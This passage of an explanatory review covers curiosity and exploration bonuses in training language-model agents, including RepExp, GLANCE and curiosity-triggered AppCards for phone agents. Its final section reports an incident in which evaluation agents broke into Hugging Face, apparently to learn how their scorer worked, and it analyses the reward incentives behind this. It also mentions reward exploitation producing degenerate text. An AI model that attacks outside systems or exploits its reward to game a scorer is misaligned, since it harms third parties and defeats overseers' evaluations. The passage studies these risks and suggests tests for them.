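The matrix Σ records which directions the group's answers already cover, and an answer that points in a rare direction gets a larger bonus. Suppose each answer is represented by a list of two numbers and λ = 1. If three answers are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), the bonus is 1/4 for each of the three and 1/2 for the fourth. If there are two answers of each kind, each of the four gets 1/3.

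The program clears Σ after every batch, so the model receives no credit or penalty for what it wrote earlier in training. Schmidhuber's argument that curiosity fades once a discovery is no longer new therefore does not apply here. An unusual answer gets a bonus of 1/2 whenever the other three answers in its group differ from it, even if the model has written it in many earlier batches. The bonus falls only when the answer becomes common within the group.

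Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct trained with this bonus solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained version did in 256. Its answers were also less probable under the original model. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that training did more than amplify existing behaviour, though improbable answers aren't necessarily better.

RepExp can also be applied during use, without any training. The model writes many answers, and the program passes only the most varied ones to a checker. With a model of 14 billion parameters, this cut the number of checks before a correct answer by half or more on four of the tasks. With the weakest models, it made no difference or worsened the results. It also didn't help when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. They suspect that less coherent answers looked novel without being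 correct.

When the exploration bonus steered each token, the model solved fewer problems than it did with ordinary generation, unless it had more than about 500 attempts. Exploration during use may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants one good answer.

Both uses select text rather than physical events, and a checker evaluates the text before it can have any consequence. In a preliminary test with protein sequences, the method reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible protein from 240.3 to 6.7. Each check was a computer prediction of the protein's structure. If a laboratory used the method to decide which sequences to make, its selections would lead to physical experiments, and the novelty score does not account for whether a protein is dangerous.

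### When nobody can check the answer

The bonuses are easier to control in maths because a program can detect wrong answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on short stories, which have no correct solution. The method rewards a story for winning comparisons against other stories by the same model, and adds new criteria one at a time. An extra experiment added the RepExp bonus with a weight of 0.1.

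| Measure | Their method | With the RepExp bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the original model, Creative Writing V3 | 69.3% | 48.9% |
| Wins against the original model, FictionBench | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| LechMazur score | 80.9 | 82.2 |

Motwani and colleagues write that such additions "sometimes offer strong gains", which is true of the last row. The first row is weak evidence of harm, because changing the order of the criteria alone moved that figure between 51.4% and 72.1%. On FictionBench, different orders gave between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the fall to 60.0% is harder to attribute to chance.

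A second bonus rewarded stories that would make the model's other stories easier to predict if it saw them as examples. This resembles a reward for learning progress, since gibberish does little to improve later predictions. With both bonuses, the win rate on FictionBench recovered to 66.0%, still below the result with neither.

The same study shows that strange output alone isn't evidence of a curiosity reward. A comparison model, trained to satisfy a fixed list of criteria with no exploration bonus, repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted meaningless characters into its stories. Any imperfect reward can lead to such text if a model is trained long enough to exploit the reward's weaknesses.

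### Error about the next view

*What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to act in visual environments. Its method, *GLANCE*, again uses prediction error about the world.

1. The model describes the present view in words, reasons about it, predicts what it will see next, and chooses an action.
2. A small network called the projector converts the model's internal state at the end of the written prediction into the format of an encoded image.
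3. A slowly changing copy of the model's image encoder encodes the view that actually follows.
4. The agent receives β times the squared distance between the two encodings, each scaled to length 1, on top of its task reward.

The squared distance between two encodings at an angle θ is 2 − 2 · cos θ, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. If the model predicts that a pushed box will end up beside the target but it stops against a wall, the bonus reflects a mistake about the box, so the agent is error-seeking in the full sense.

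The tests included box-pushing puzzles, a hazardous grid, indoor navigation and a simulated robot arm. The overall score rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when task rewards were frequent, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when they were rarer. Combined with a third training algorithm, *GLANCE* raised the robot arm's success rate from 25% to 66% but slightly lowered the navigation score. Performance was best with β between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.5, the bonus distracted the agent from its task and led to what Li and colleagues call noisy exploration.

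The bonus in *GLANCE* faded too early because the projector soon learned to match the encodings, and the agent stopped exploring before it had mastered the tasks. *GLANCE* therefore resets the projector to random values whenever the error stops changing for a while. The error then jumps, and the agent visits familiar situations again. In the plotted training runs, the success rate rose after each reset.

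A reset removes one of the protections described earlier, which is that the bonus for a learnable hazard fades as the agent learns. In the ledge example, a reset after the nineteenth jump would return the bonus for jumping to its starting value of 2. The bonus in safe places would also rise, so how strongly the ledge attracted the agent would depend on which errors fell faster afterwards. In the puzzles and the hazardous grid, the agent could make mistakes it couldn't undo, but the main results are success rates, which don't measure how many of these mistakes it made while learning.

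### Surprise as a reason to look something up

*GLANCE* applies its reward during training. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses surprise during the task itself, in agents that operate phone apps in response to a spoken or written request. It compares what the agent expected to see on the next screen with what it then saw.

The agent's language model first gives probabilities for the words of a description of the next screen. After the action, it gives new probabilities with the actual screen as input. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference:

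JS = ½ · KL(before ‖ average of the two) + ½ · KL(after ‖ average of the two)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For example, if the agent gives a 90% chance to a confirmation and 10% to an error message, and the new screen reverses these numbers, the divergence is about 0.53. The full method adds a small term for unlikely words it doesn't track individually, then sums the weighted results for each app.

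When the sum for an app exceeds a threshold, the system searches documentation, program code and records of earlier tasks. It condenses the results into an "AppCard", a short guide to the app's functions and buttons. The next time a task needs the app, the system adds the AppCard to the model's instructions.

Here a high prediction error makes the agent search for information about the app, and the agent gets no reward for finding another surprising screen. A random advertisement could push the summed error over the threshold and trigger a useless search, but it gives the agent no reason to keep opening the page that shows it. In this respect the agent resembles those that ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

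The test used AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in about twenty apps. AppCards raised the success rate by an average of six percentage points across several language models, and the best result was 88.8%, with GPT-5. The same version of the agent had reached 78.4% without the cards, but that run combined GPT-5 with a second language model, so the roughly ten-point difference does not isolate the effect of the cards.

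These agents can do harm even without a reward for prediction error. AndroidWorld includes messaging and finance apps, and someone who installs such an agent on a personal phone gives it access to real contacts and accounts. The agent can also measure surprise only after it acts, which is too late to prevent some mistakes. If it sends a private message to the wrong person, the unexpected screen may prompt it to read the manual, but the message has already been sent.

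AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for results with high Bayesian surprise, meaning results that would change its beliefs considerably. This measure is close to the information gain defined earlier. Such a search needs a separate limit on harm if it chooses real experiments rather than recorded data.

### What remains after training

For the systems above, the three questions have these answers.

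| System | What the signal measures | When it acts | What the agent's choices affected in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | Improbability of the model's own text, or disagreement about reward | Training | Answers to maths problems |
| MERCI | Rarity of the model's own text | Training | Maths answers and database queries |
| RepExp | Difference from other answers | Training or use | Text and protein sequences |
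| GLANCE | Error about the next view | Training | Simulated environments |
| AppCards | Mismatch between expected and actual screen | Use, as a trigger and not a reward | Apps in a benchmark |

A bonus used only during training can still affect what the agent does later. Tuyls and colleagues tested their trained model without any bonus, and its answers remained less probable under the original model. A model trained to seek prediction errors in a simulator might likewise keep seeking them when it controls a real machine. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical agents, one with the bonus and one without, and comparing how often each enters unfamiliar or harmful situations in a new environment. The scores reported for these systems measure success at tasks, which doesn't show whether the agents still seek prediction errors.

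Whether a deployed model keeps learning matters for a different reason. If its parameters are fixed, experience no longer improves its predictions. An agent that computed an error bonus during use would then keep receiving it for events that a learning agent would soon predict well, and could keep seeking out those events indefinitely. Some systems improve without changing their parameters, as the mobile agent does by storing AppCards. A developer may also train the next version on records of use, in which case a bonus could again have an effect during that training.

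The training studies describe their bonuses in detail, but they mostly used openly available models with three to eight billion parameters. Researchers at Tencent worked on CDE and MERCI, and researchers at Microsoft on RepExp, which shows interest within large companies but not that their products were trained with such rewards. If a product's documentation doesn't mention an exploration bonus, the developer may have used none or may have kept the training method private. To assess a particular product, an outsider would need to know what the training reward included, whether any bonus ended before release, and whether the parameters still change during use.

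### An incident and its possible causes

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An ordinary task reward can give an agent an incentive to go to great lengths for information, as these agents did, even though the behavior looks like curiosity. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for passing a test and has a 20% chance of passing. If knowledge of the scorer would raise that chance to 60%, it would raise the agent's expected reward by 0.4. The agent will try to get that knowledge whenever it expects to lose less than 0.4 in reward by doing so, even if it receives no reward for surprise. Damage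 to another company's systems won't affect this choice unless someone has included the damage in the reward or blocked the action.

METR explains the attack by its purpose, without referring to a curiosity reward. The agent may still have been trained with one, because an agent's apparent purpose can't reveal every term of its training reward. Training records would show whether the reward included a curiosity term. If it did, comparing the agent with one trained without that term could show whether the term made the attack more likely.

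Experiments in a sealed copy of the environment could also separate the two explanations. An agent that seeks the information only to raise its score should stop investigating the scorer once the score no longer affects its reward. An agent that seeks prediction errors should keep investigating the scorer for as long as it predicts the scorer poorly, and should also investigate unpredictable sources unrelated to the test.
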